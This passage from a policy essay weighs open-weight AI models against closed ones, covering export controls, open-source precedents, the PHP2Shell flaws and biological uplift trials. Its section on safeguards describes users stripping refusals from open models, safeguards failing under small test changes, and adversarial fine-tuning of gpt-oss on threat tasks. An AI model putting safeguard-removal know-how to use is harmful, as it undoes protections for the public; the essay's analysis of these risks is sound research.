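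That would be a serious setback for a newspaper defending its computers, but it would not end open models. The estimate is probably optimistic, because American developers learn from Chinese releases and might slow down without them. They would also have less competition and therefore less reason to publish.

### What Washington can do

The American government can't order Moonshot to stop publishing its models, but it has some power over the companies that host them and over the chips Moonshot uses to train them.

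Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whose analysis Interconnected discusses, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid Americans from using weights they had simply downloaded. A download might count as a transfer of information, which some of the relevant laws exempt. But an American host that signs an agreement with Moonshot under K3's licence is plainly doing business with the company, and the agreement would be illegal if the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list. The Commerce Department can also block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries on national security grounds, but has rarely done so.

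An American host might then be able to run its copy of K3 but have no lawful way to sell access to it. Under an MIT licence, the host would have needed no agreement with Moonshot, and the government would have had a weaker case. By asking for a share of the revenue, Moonshot gave Washington a way to restrict a model that was already public. Private copies and foreign hosts would be harder to restrict, so the measure would mainly affect American customers.

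Control over chips affects later models. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. The Business Times (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

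If each new Moonshot model is three months behind at release and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If releases are a year apart, the lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Releases from other developers would shorten these gaps, but other Chinese developers face the same rule. Having fewer chips might also put Moonshot's models further behind at release.

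People who fear misuse may welcome this because it would give defenders more time. The rule also weakens open weights as a hedge against the leading American companies, whether or not anyone in Washington intends that. AsiaOne notes that chip controls have already helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead.

### Rivals that others learn from

Closed developers may have some control over open models too, because many developers train partly on other models' answers. They can restrict this by banning suspicious accounts, limiting each customer's queries, or keeping their best models to themselves. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its models, and Alibaba has denied it.

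Outsiders have trouble judging such disputes because the closed developer holds the account records and the accused company holds the training records. Claude-like phrasing in a model is weak evidence of distillation, since the internet now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. Even proof of distillation wouldn't show how much of the model's ability came from it. Alderson points out that distillation also requires a strong base model, so a company can't reach the frontier by copying without doing a good deal of its own work.

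The effect of the crackdown on distillation that Amodei wants depends on how much distillation contributes to open models, which is uncertain. If it adds only the last few percentage points on a benchmark, a crackdown would do little to reduce the supply of open models or slow the spread of dangerous abilities. If it supplies most of what keeps open models close to the frontier, then they depend on the same closed developers they are supposed to protect people from, and a crackdown would do a lot to reduce their supply and slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

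## Whether open-source software limited platform and cloud concentration

Supporters of open weights, including the signatories of the July 2026 letter, often cite open-source software as a precedent. Programmers have been sharing code on open terms for more than thirty years, long enough to see who gained power from it. Open code made it much harder for one company to own an essential program, but a few companies still came to dominate the data centres, app stores and browsers built on that code. In two of the cases below, the dominant company had itself published the code.

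### Linux and the cloud

In the early 1990s, a company that needed a powerful server usually bought one from Sun, IBM or Hewlett-Packard, along with the manufacturer's own version of the Unix operating system. Switching manufacturers could mean reworking every program. Linux, which Linus Torvalds first published in 1991, ran on cheap PCs from any maker. Start-ups could run websites using Linux and Apache, a free program that sends web pages to browsers, without paying for an operating system. By November 2017, the world's 500 fastest supercomputers all ran Linux.

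No company can make Linux proprietary, because thousands of programmers and their employers own the copyright in parts of it, and nearly all of them would have to agree to change its licence. The licence also requires anyone who distributes an altered version to share the source code. But cloud companies can run an altered version on their own machines and rent out access to it without sharing the code.

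Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. Linux helped because Amazon could install it on any number of machines without paying a fee for each. In the third quarter of 2026, customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the leading companies' shares.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
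| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the top three companies' combined share rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025. It has since returned to about 61%, so it has barely changed while the market has grown to two and a half times its earlier size.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud was not working well. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) puts Microsoft's and Amazon's shares of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area at 30 to 40% each, and Google's at 5 to 10%. Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider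 each year.

According to the CMA, challengers struggle because new providers must invest heavily in data centres and networks, and the biggest providers have lower average costs. Customers who want to leave must also pay egress fees to move their data out and adapt to services that work differently. To illustrate the possible cost of weak competition, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

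These barriers exist even when the cloud provider doesn't own the operating system. A hospital group that runs its software on Linux in Amazon's cloud can run it on Linux in Google's, but to switch, it still has to move its data, rebuild its security settings and retrain its staff.

The CMA examined Microsoft products such as Windows Server and found that Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more for some of them than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. No cloud company can charge its rivals more for Linux in this way, because no single company owns the code. The cloud would therefore probably be more concentrated if Linux didn't exist, though this is a guess that nobody can test.

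Open-source software did not limit cloud concentration, and regulators are now trying to. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that they would change their egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and how well their services work with other clouds. Tech Policy Press points out that these promises are not binding, and that the CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software but none into Amazon. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in October it proposed to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on the company, and that it thought both companies could do more for cloud customers. In November it asked developers how they manage access to their systems and how they use Kubernetes, an open-source tool from Google that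 runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes makes programs easier to move between clouds, but each cloud has its own system for managing access.

Customers can also still own their machines. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes an analyst's estimate that the cloud handled 36% of the world's computing work in 2025 and that machines on customers' own premises handled another 36%.

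Beyond vendor lock-in, Linux is a poor test of whether open code protects people from their rulers, because rulers use it too. North Korea's government based its Red Star operating system on Linux. The German researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess analyzed it in 2015 and found that it secretly marks documents and pictures, which would let officials trace the people who passed them on. Journalists and dissidents elsewhere use Tails, a version of Linux designed to leave no trace on the computer.

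### Android

In 2005, Google bought the company that first developed Android, and it publishes the source code of each new version. Any phone maker may change that code and sell phones that run the modified version, called a fork. Manufacturers therefore didn't have to write an operating system or pay for one. The European Commission, while prosecuting Google, accepted that Android had created opportunities for Google's competitors. Sharma (2026) reports in *Android just had one of its worst quarters, and Apple is benefiting* that Android accounted for 74% of the smartphones sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and Apple's iOS for 21%.

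The open code leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store, from which most people outside China get their apps. Google used contracts for those apps to control what manufacturers did with the code. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a summary of the latest ruling, describes three kinds of agreement:

- To get the Play Store, a manufacturer had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser on its phones.
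- To get the Play Store and Google Search, it also had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved.
- Some manufacturers and phone networks received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

The promise about unapproved versions applied even to phones without Google apps. A manufacturer that sold 50 million ordinary Android phones a year and tried out a fork on one million more would have risked losing access to the Play Store for all 50 million.

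Amazon ran into this problem with its own fork, Fire OS. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), six of the largest manufacturers refused to make devices for Amazon and raised the concern that doing so would break their agreements with Google. The lower court accepted that Fire OS may also have failed for other reasons. Many apps depended on connections to Google's own services, which the open code didn't include, so they wouldn't work properly on a fork without expensive changes. The gap between those services and the open code grew throughout the period the Commission investigated.

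Google argued that the agreements paid for a free operating system and prevented incompatible versions from damaging it. The lower court found that Google hadn't proved the first point. On the second, it accepted that Google could set compatibility rules for phones with Google's apps, but not that it could shut forks out of the market altogether. Google could have protected its reputation by, for example, reserving the name "Android" for approved phones.

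In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. The lower court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, after finding that the Commission hadn't proved its case on the revenue-sharing agreements, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. The final ruling came more than thirteen years after rivals first complained in March 2013, too late to be much help to a company that needed a fork to succeed in 2014.

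#### What Huawei could keep

Of these cases, that of the Chinese phone maker Huawei came closest to political exclusion. In May 2019 the American government restricted Huawei's access to American technology, and its new phones lost Google's apps. The government couldn't take back the open Android code, and Huawei kept using it. That August, Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS (Fortune, 2024). Early phone versions reused parts of Android's open code and ran Android apps. By the third quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS had 22% of phone sales in China and 5% worldwide.

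This supports the argument that a government can't switch off copies. But the fallback was much more useful to Huawei than it would have been to a small European phone maker. Huawei had thousands of engineers, and its customers in China lost very little because Google's apps were already unavailable there. Even so, its sales abroad collapsed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s home-grown software advances, as HarmonyOS installed on 55 million phones* describes HarmonyOS as a closed system built on an open-source project, OpenHarmony.

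#### A slower supply of code

Google also decides when outsiders get new code. It used to publish the source with each quarterly version of Android, but since the start of 2026 it has done so only in the second and fourth quarters. heise online's *Android* (2026) explains that independent versions such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS depend on these releases. The developers of these versions now get changes that Google ships in the first or third quarter about three months later. Winaero adds that Google now develops all of Android in private, whereas it used to develop some components in public.

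None of this breaks Android's licence, which lets people use the published code but doesn't oblige Google to publish more. Users of open weights likewise depend on developers to keep releasing new ones.

### Chromium

Google builds its Chrome browser on Chromium, an open-source project that Opera, Brave, Vivaldi and Microsoft's Edge also use. A browser's engine turns a page's code into what the user sees, and writing one takes hundreds of specialists. In December 2018, Microsoft announced that it would replace its own engine with Chromium's. The switch made it cheaper for Microsoft to stay in the browser market, but it left only three major engines, from Google, Apple and Mozilla.

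Google says it made about 94% of the changes to Chromium in 2024. Other companies can reject a change, but they must then maintain their own version of that part of the code, which gets harder each time Google alters the code around it. When Google replaced the system that many ad blockers relied on, Brave and Vivaldi could offer blockers built into their browsers. Brave also said it would try to keep a few of the older extensions working. Their users therefore kept a choice that Chrome's users lost, although neither company could make Google reverse its decision.

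The history of Chrome's browser engine shows that the steward of an open-source project can lose control of it. Apple built WebKit by forking a volunteer project called KHTML. Google used WebKit in Chrome for more than four years, then forked it in 2013 to take it in a different direction. Both forks succeeded, but Apple and Google could pay for large teams to maintain them.

Because so many browsers share one engine, a single flaw can also affect them all. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered the same risk for AI in 2024. Its *Competition, Innovation, and Research* suggests that open weights could reduce society's dependence on one or two models, but that an open model could also become popular enough to create the same dependence.

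### When the owner changes the licence

Companies that made open-source databases and other tools for running websites paid for most of the development, but Amazon and other cloud companies then sold the software as a service. Four of the developers replaced their open-source licences with stricter ones.

| Company and program | What the program does | Date of change | Fork | Main early backers of the fork |
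|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Stores records in a flexible format | October 2018 | No major fork | None |
| Elastic's Elasticsearch | Searches large collections of text | January 2021 | OpenSearch | Amazon |
| HashiCorp's Terraform | Sets up cloud machines from written instructions | August 2023 | OpenTofu | Smaller companies such as Spacelift and env0 |
| Redis | Keeps data in fast memory | March 2024 | Valkey | Amazon, Google and Oracle |

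MongoDB's new licence, which Elastic and Redis later adopted as one of their options, requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the code for nearly everything they use to run that service. The big cloud providers were never likely to agree to that. HashiCorp was more worried about smaller companies that had built rival products on Terraform, so its licence forbids competing uses. Each version becomes open source after four years. An AI developer could make the same promise about its closed weights, giving customers the fixed date that Alderson's comparison with generic drugs lacks, but four years would be far too long to wait for a model.

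None of the four could withdraw the older versions. The Valkey project began within about a week of Redis's announcement, starting from the last version released under the old licence. Customers could switch without rewriting their programs because Valkey accepted the same commands. Amazon later priced its hosted Valkey a fifth to a third below its hosted Redis, so customers who switched saved money. The right to leave worked here much as supporters of open weights say it should.

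Forking worked because somebody else paid for the maintenance. Valkey had the support of three of the world's largest cloud companies, which wanted to keep selling the service. OpenTofu is a more encouraging example for smaller companies, since several of them pooled their engineers and put the project under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that no single company owns. In MongoDB's case, Amazon responded with its own closed database, which imitated MongoDB's interface. Customers could switch to it, but they would be moving to another proprietary supplier.

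Elastic restored an open-source option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. Executives at both companies wrote that their license restrictions had worked, since Amazon was now maintaining its own fork. The threat of losing users probably also contributed, but the executives had an obvious reason not to emphasize it. Moonshot's conditions for companies that host Kimi K3 address the same problem Elastic and Redis had with cloud providers, but Moonshot set them when it first published the weights rather than adding them later.

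### Who received the value

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* that programmers would charge about $4.15 billion to rewrite the most widely used open-source code once. If every company that used the code had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would have to spend about three and a half times as much on software as they do. About 5% of the developers produced more than 95% of the $8.8 trillion in value.

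The larger figure is roughly 2,100 times the smaller one, which shows how much companies save by not repeating each other's work. But the larger figure doesn't measure what the world would lose without open source, because if nobody had written a free web server, most companies would have bought one from a software firm instead of writing their own.

The same method would give absurd results for AI. If a model cost $500 million to train and 10,000 organisations used its weights, the method would give a value of $5 trillion, although hardly any of them would train such a model themselves. A better measure is what each organisation would pay for its next-best choice. The hospital group, for example, would save £800,000 a year, minus the cost of switching, by leaving its closed supplier.

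Neither of the paper's figures shows how the savings affected competition. A small website and a cloud company with a million servers can both use Linux for free, but the cloud company saves far more in licence fees. It can pass those savings on to its customers, or keep them if customers find it hard to leave. The high returns the CMA found suggest that Amazon and Microsoft have kept much of what they gained, though the CMA didn't measure how much of that gain came from open-source code.

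NTIA draws similar lessons from the history of open source, citing evidence that it has added trillions to the world economy and an argument that it has increased global inequality. It also notes that large technology companies came to power during an era of open-source software, and that a company can strengthen its position by publishing code, because other people then adopt its standards and improve its systems for free. NTIA feared that open weights might make the industry look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff.

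### How far the comparison applies to models

Open-weight models are more like Android and Redis than like Linux. One company usually makes each model and can close the next version without anyone else's permission. Linux's strongest protection against being closed is that thousands of contributors each own part of it, and no leading open-weight model has a comparable protection.

The comparison with Redis holds for copies people already have, which they can keep using whatever the developer does next. As with Linux, some of the benefit of open weights goes to companies that sell something the free product needs. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, reporters asked Microsoft why it would support a competitor to OpenAI's models. According to NTIA, a spokesperson replied that giving developers a choice would help Microsoft remain the preferred cloud for AI work.

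The comparison is much weaker for developing new versions. Fifty engineers at $300,000 each could maintain a fork of a database for $15 million a year, but keeping a fork of Kimi K3 near the frontier would take hundreds of millions of dollars for each new model. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, twelve times what Hoffmann and his co-authors estimated it would cost to rewrite the world's most widely used open-source code. Public projects have been far smaller. NTIA compares the $2.6 billion that American planners requested over six years for a national AI research resource with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024 alone.

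#### Why volunteers can't patch a model

A volunteer who finds a bug in Valkey can change ten lines of code and send the change to the maintainers, who can read it, test it and combine it with hundreds of others. Over the years, small contributions from strangers improve the program.

Nobody can read a change to a model's weights in this way. Fine-tuning adjusts a very large number of values, and no small group of them neatly corresponds to one fact or skill. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes K3 on discharge letters and a law firm fine-tunes it on contracts. Researchers can merge the two models, and the result is sometimes good at both jobs, but they have to test it to find out. When Moonshot publishes a successor, the hospital and the law firm will have to fine-tune again.

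Volunteers can share training examples, which will work with later models too. They also improve the ordinary open-source software that runs the models, such as vLLM and SGLang, which makes every open model cheaper to use. But NTIA points out that developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, whereas a closed developer can learn from its customers' conversations and complaints.

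#### Hardware and habit

Linux spread partly because people could install it on a PC they already had. The best open models need expensive chips, so most users rent the chips, often from the same companies that dominate the cloud. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA that the big cloud companies let customers run open models but have no obligation to, and could favour their own models. That would be a serious problem if three companies hosted nearly everything, but the number of independent hosts offering K3 suggests that it isn't one yet.

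In 2024 NTIA thought open weights would probably have little effect on the companies making the most advanced models, because so few organisations had the compute to compete with them. It expected more competition among products built on top of the models. Chinese open models have since put more pressure on the leading companies than that prediction implied, even though compute is still concentrated.

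AI models are easier to replace than phone operating systems. A fork of Android is of little use without apps, and thousands of outside developers have to make sure their apps work on it. A model mostly exchanges text with its users, so a customer can switch to another without waiting for anyone else to adapt. Open weights may therefore protect customers from vendor lock-in better than Android's open code did. That could change if agents come to rely on a single company's harness for payments, identity checks and access to other services, because the harness's owner could set terms for model developers much as Google did for phone makers.

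## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Open-source software is also the usual precedent for the claim that openness makes people safer. Anyone can read Linux's code, so defenders can look for flaws in it as easily as attackers can. The signatories of the July 2026 letter applied similar reasoning to open weights. In the statement Anthropic published three days later, Amodei replied that broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

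The offence-defence balance compares the resources attackers and defenders each need to win. It depends mainly on the resources an attack takes relative to the defence, how fast defenders can deploy that defence, who owns what the defence requires, and whether one success is enough for the attacker. Software attacks and engineered diseases differ on all four factors.

| | Attacks on software | Engineered disease |
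|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | AI makes finding flaws cheaper for both sides | An attacker needs one agent that works, while defenders may have to protect everybody |
| Speed of defence | Weeks or months to write a difficult patch, minutes to install it | Months or years to develop, make and distribute a vaccine |
| Who holds the defences | Programmers, hosting companies and everyone who runs a server | Governments, drug companies, laboratories and hospitals |
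| Effect of one success | Usually harms one organisation, though a shared flaw can expose many | Could spread around the world |

### How the balance changes with scale

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, extra investment favours the attacker when both sides are spending little, and the defender when both are spending a lot. For example, if each side has only a few soldiers on a long border, the invader can look for an unguarded stretch. Once the defender has enough troops to guard the whole border, the invader gains much less from sending more.

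A simple calculation shows the same pattern for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a probability p of finding any one of them. Defenders fix what they find, and attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed. The chance that attackers get in is 1−(1−p(1−p))^10. It is about 9% when p is 1%, because attackers rarely find a flaw. It rises to 94% when p is 50%, then falls back to 9% when p is 99%, because defenders rarely miss one. If open models raise p for everybody, they could make software less safe for a while and safer later.

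The defenders' advantage depends on users installing the fixes. If one fix in five never reaches the server, the attackers' chance of success is still 90% when both sides find 99% of the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar problem with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which assumes that companies invest in defence. Some do, but the paper is about organisations that lag behind in security. An open model gives a regional newspaper a cheap way to look for flaws, but the newspaper still needs a technician with time to fix them.

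*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that small changes in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get past each defence, can greatly change the chance of a breach. If an intruder has to get past ten defences, each with a 50% chance of stopping them, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If AI speeds up attackers so that each defence stops only 40%, about one in 165 succeeds, and the defender needs four more defences to bring the rate back below one in 1,000. Defenders can slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

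When attacks are very cheap, a defender may gain more from recovering faster than from looking for more flaws. In one test of the model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender did best by putting all its extra spending into faster response. This cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with a plan that could spend extra only on finding flaws. These results come from a model, not real networks, but they suggest that a hospital worried about criminals with open models should practise restoring its files.

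### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

People had known about part of the problem for two years. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the engineer Mihail Kirov recalls reporting two defects in the same code during a 2024 audit. The auditors filed one of them as a crash. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that work on a fix repeatedly stalled. The small team of maintainers feared that a bad fix would break other people's software, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the defect to take over a server.

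In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif showed that with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Kirov, three teams independently turned the defect into a working attack within six weeks. The code hadn't changed since the audit, but investigating it now took much less effort. In this case the ability to attack also helped defenders, because a working attack made clear how urgent the repair was.

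Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the flaws were kept secret for about ten weeks and that the fix changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Details leaked the day before the planned release, so the maintainers published early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October, so somebody may have learned of them before the leak.

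The first reports after the release were reassuring. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attackers had made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. There was still no sign of widespread exploitation. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. But another firm, Trail of Bits, had privately built an attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers.

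Later reports were more worrying. Two weeks after the release, Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) counted nearly 30 million servers without the update. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a chained exploit as "ravaging" servers, and the threat-monitoring service OffSeq listed confirmed attacks, including some on Palo Alto Networks devices. These claims are weaker evidence than a count of victims, but they are a good reason not to assume that the finding of 26 October still held in the following weeks. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

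The case supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports wide access. Calif used a closed model, and the maintainers had weeks to work before the public knew. Three friendly teams found the attack in six weeks, an average of one every two weeks. If as many hostile teams had had equally good models and made discoveries at the same steady rate, the chance that none of them would find the attack during a ten-week repair would be below 1%. With a tenth as many hostile teams, it would be about 60%.

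Supporters of open weights can reply that PHP's maintainers shouldn't have had to wait for AI companies to review their code. With an equally capable open model, they could have tested the old crash report themselves. They could then have found the flaw on their own, but they would still have had too few people who understood PHP well enough to repair it. Open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months that summer, so a similar ten-week repair could be finished before open models caught up. Updating the last 30 million servers could take much longer. One hosting company can patch thousands of sites in an afternoon, but a server its owner has forgotten may never get the fix.

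### What biological trials have found

Researchers measure biological uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone, by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. In a January 2024 study, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks related to making a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

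Later models did much better on written tasks. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

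Laboratory work is harder to do from written advice. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

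This trial is the best evidence of the three about what novices can physically do, but it could easily have missed a real effect. Because so few people finished, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. This trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are weaker than the best models anyone could download by December 2026.

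### Why defence may be slower in biology

Amodei worries that a biological attack could come quickly while a defence took years, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid vaccines. AI could speed up vaccine design, but that was already the fastest step. Scientists designed the first of those vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, and regulators authorised them within a year, but making and distributing billions of doses took much longer.

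Having a better model than the attacker may not help much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable system for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage, though this is only one study.

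Garfinkel and Dafoe's reassuring result for high levels of investment is also harder to apply here. A software patch closes a flaw on every machine that installs it, and a program has a limited number of flaws. A vaccine usually protects against only one virus or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose another. Masks, cleaner indoor air and screening of DNA orders work against many agents at once, so they come closest to covering every route of attack. Governments can prepare these defenses before anyone knows which disease is coming, but they need funding that an open model doesn't provide.

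Publishing the weights also gives less extra help to defenders in biology than in software. The people who would develop a vaccine work for a limited number of companies, universities and public laboratories, so a closed developer could vet them all and give them access, whereas nobody could vet everyone who runs a web server. Publishing also gives potential attackers a model that nobody monitors. Novices still struggle in the laboratory, which limits the danger but doesn't make the defence any faster.

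### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a six-step framework for estimating it. The table applies its steps to an imagined open model that is good at attacking outdated PHP servers.

| Step | The PHP example |
|---|---|
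| Specify the threat model | Criminals take over unpatched servers to steal data |
| Assess the risk without open models | Skilled groups can already build an attack |
| Assess existing defences | A patch exists, but millions of servers lack it |
| Estimate the marginal risk | Count how many more criminals could attack, and how much sooner |
| Judge how hard the extra risk is to defend against | Easy for a large host, hard for an abandoned website |
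| State the assumptions and uncertainty | Nobody knows how many criminals lack only the skill |

Kapoor and his co-authors found that the research available in early 2024 was insufficient to establish how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that some studies disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, a study showing that a model gives dangerous answers doesn't conflict with one showing that a search engine gives them too.

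The choice of baseline can determine whether an open model appears to help attackers more than defenders. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that analysts can compare an open model with closed models or with older technology. A closed model with the same capabilities is a poor baseline if it refuses to use them to help criminals.

Each strong open model raises the baseline against which later releases are judged. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of its biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. That was a reasonable argument for publishing the model, but the next developer can make the same argument with gpt-oss included in the baseline. Transformer calls this approach "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks,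 without comparable evaluations.

OpenAI's warning about a series of small increases applies here. Suppose the best open model gives a determined novice a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project, and each new release adds half a percentage point. After twelve releases the chance is 8%. Since nobody can recall the earlier models, only better defences can lower it. A regulator should therefore limit the total chance as well as the increase from each release.

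Releasing a model also brings less benefit if a similar one is already public, just as it does in the two-period model when a rival releases at the same time. Developers who argue that their model is harmless because rivals exist can't also claim the full value of openness for it.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

An open model's safeguards have to be in the weights, and users can remove simple ones. According to Transformer, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models that users have modified to remove refusals, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

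A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models with safeguards added after training, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool.

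Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A model can be a good tutor or translator without knowing much virology. But hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove a model's hacking knowledge without also weakening its programming. Filtering by topic also requires the developer to know in advance which topics are dangerous.

Other researchers have tried to erase knowledge from finished models, a technique called unlearning, or to train models so that later changes don't undo their safeguards. Transformer reports criticism that these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get round, but says it is too early to dismiss them. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that some safeguards that had held up in their inventors' tests failed after small changes to the tests, so the reliability of a claim of tamper resistance depends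 on how hard people have tried to break the safeguard.

AE Studio and Anthropic have tried putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add modules to a network and update them selectively during training, so that each specialises in a subject such as virology or cybersecurity. The developer can then provide a version without a given module. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules gave results close to filtering the training data. Supporting five combinations of abilities cost a fifth as much as training a separate filtered model for each.

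Amodei cites this work as a possible way to make open weights safer. It might also let a developer publish most of a model now and decide about the rest later, preserving some of the options each side wants. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. And if the developer withheld the cybersecurity module, the newspaper would lose the ability it most needs against a hostile state, while the developer and its approved customers would keep that ability.

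*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's tests of what would happen if gpt-oss's safeguards failed. OpenAI trained versions of the model on biological-threat tasks and hacking exercises, but they still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The test was fairly demanding because OpenAI has better training tools than most attackers. But gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. The result can't show that a much stronger model would be safe to publish, and the test itself doesn't protect anyone from such a model.

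A breakable safeguard is still useful if breaking it is harder for an attacker than the next-best way of getting the same help. If one developer spends heavily on filtering out virology and another publishes an equally capable model without doing so, attackers will use the second. Filtering therefore protects the public much better if every developer at that level does it.

### Evidence that should change people's minds

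In cybersecurity, the most useful evidence would come from investigations of real break-ins that record whether the attackers used an open model, whether a patch was available, and how long the victim had gone without installing it. If open models reached the hacking ability of an earlier closed model and losses at small organisations didn't rise over the following year, critics should worry less about releasing models at that level. If attackers needed less and less time to exploit a published patch while small organisations installed patches no faster, supporters should accept that equal access was helping attackers more.

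In biology, a larger version of Active Site's trial could test the best open models with their refusals removed, under strict security and with harmless substitutes for dangerous agents. If novices using the models completed the work three times as often as novices with only the internet, supporters would struggle to defend releasing more capable models. If a trial with several hundred people in each group found no difference, critics should drop the claim that those particular models help novices, though experts might still benefit. Amodei's argument also depends on defence being slow. A government could test that by asking its laboratories and manufacturers to produce a million doses of a vaccine against a harmless virus new to them. If they did so within three months, his case would be considerably weaker.

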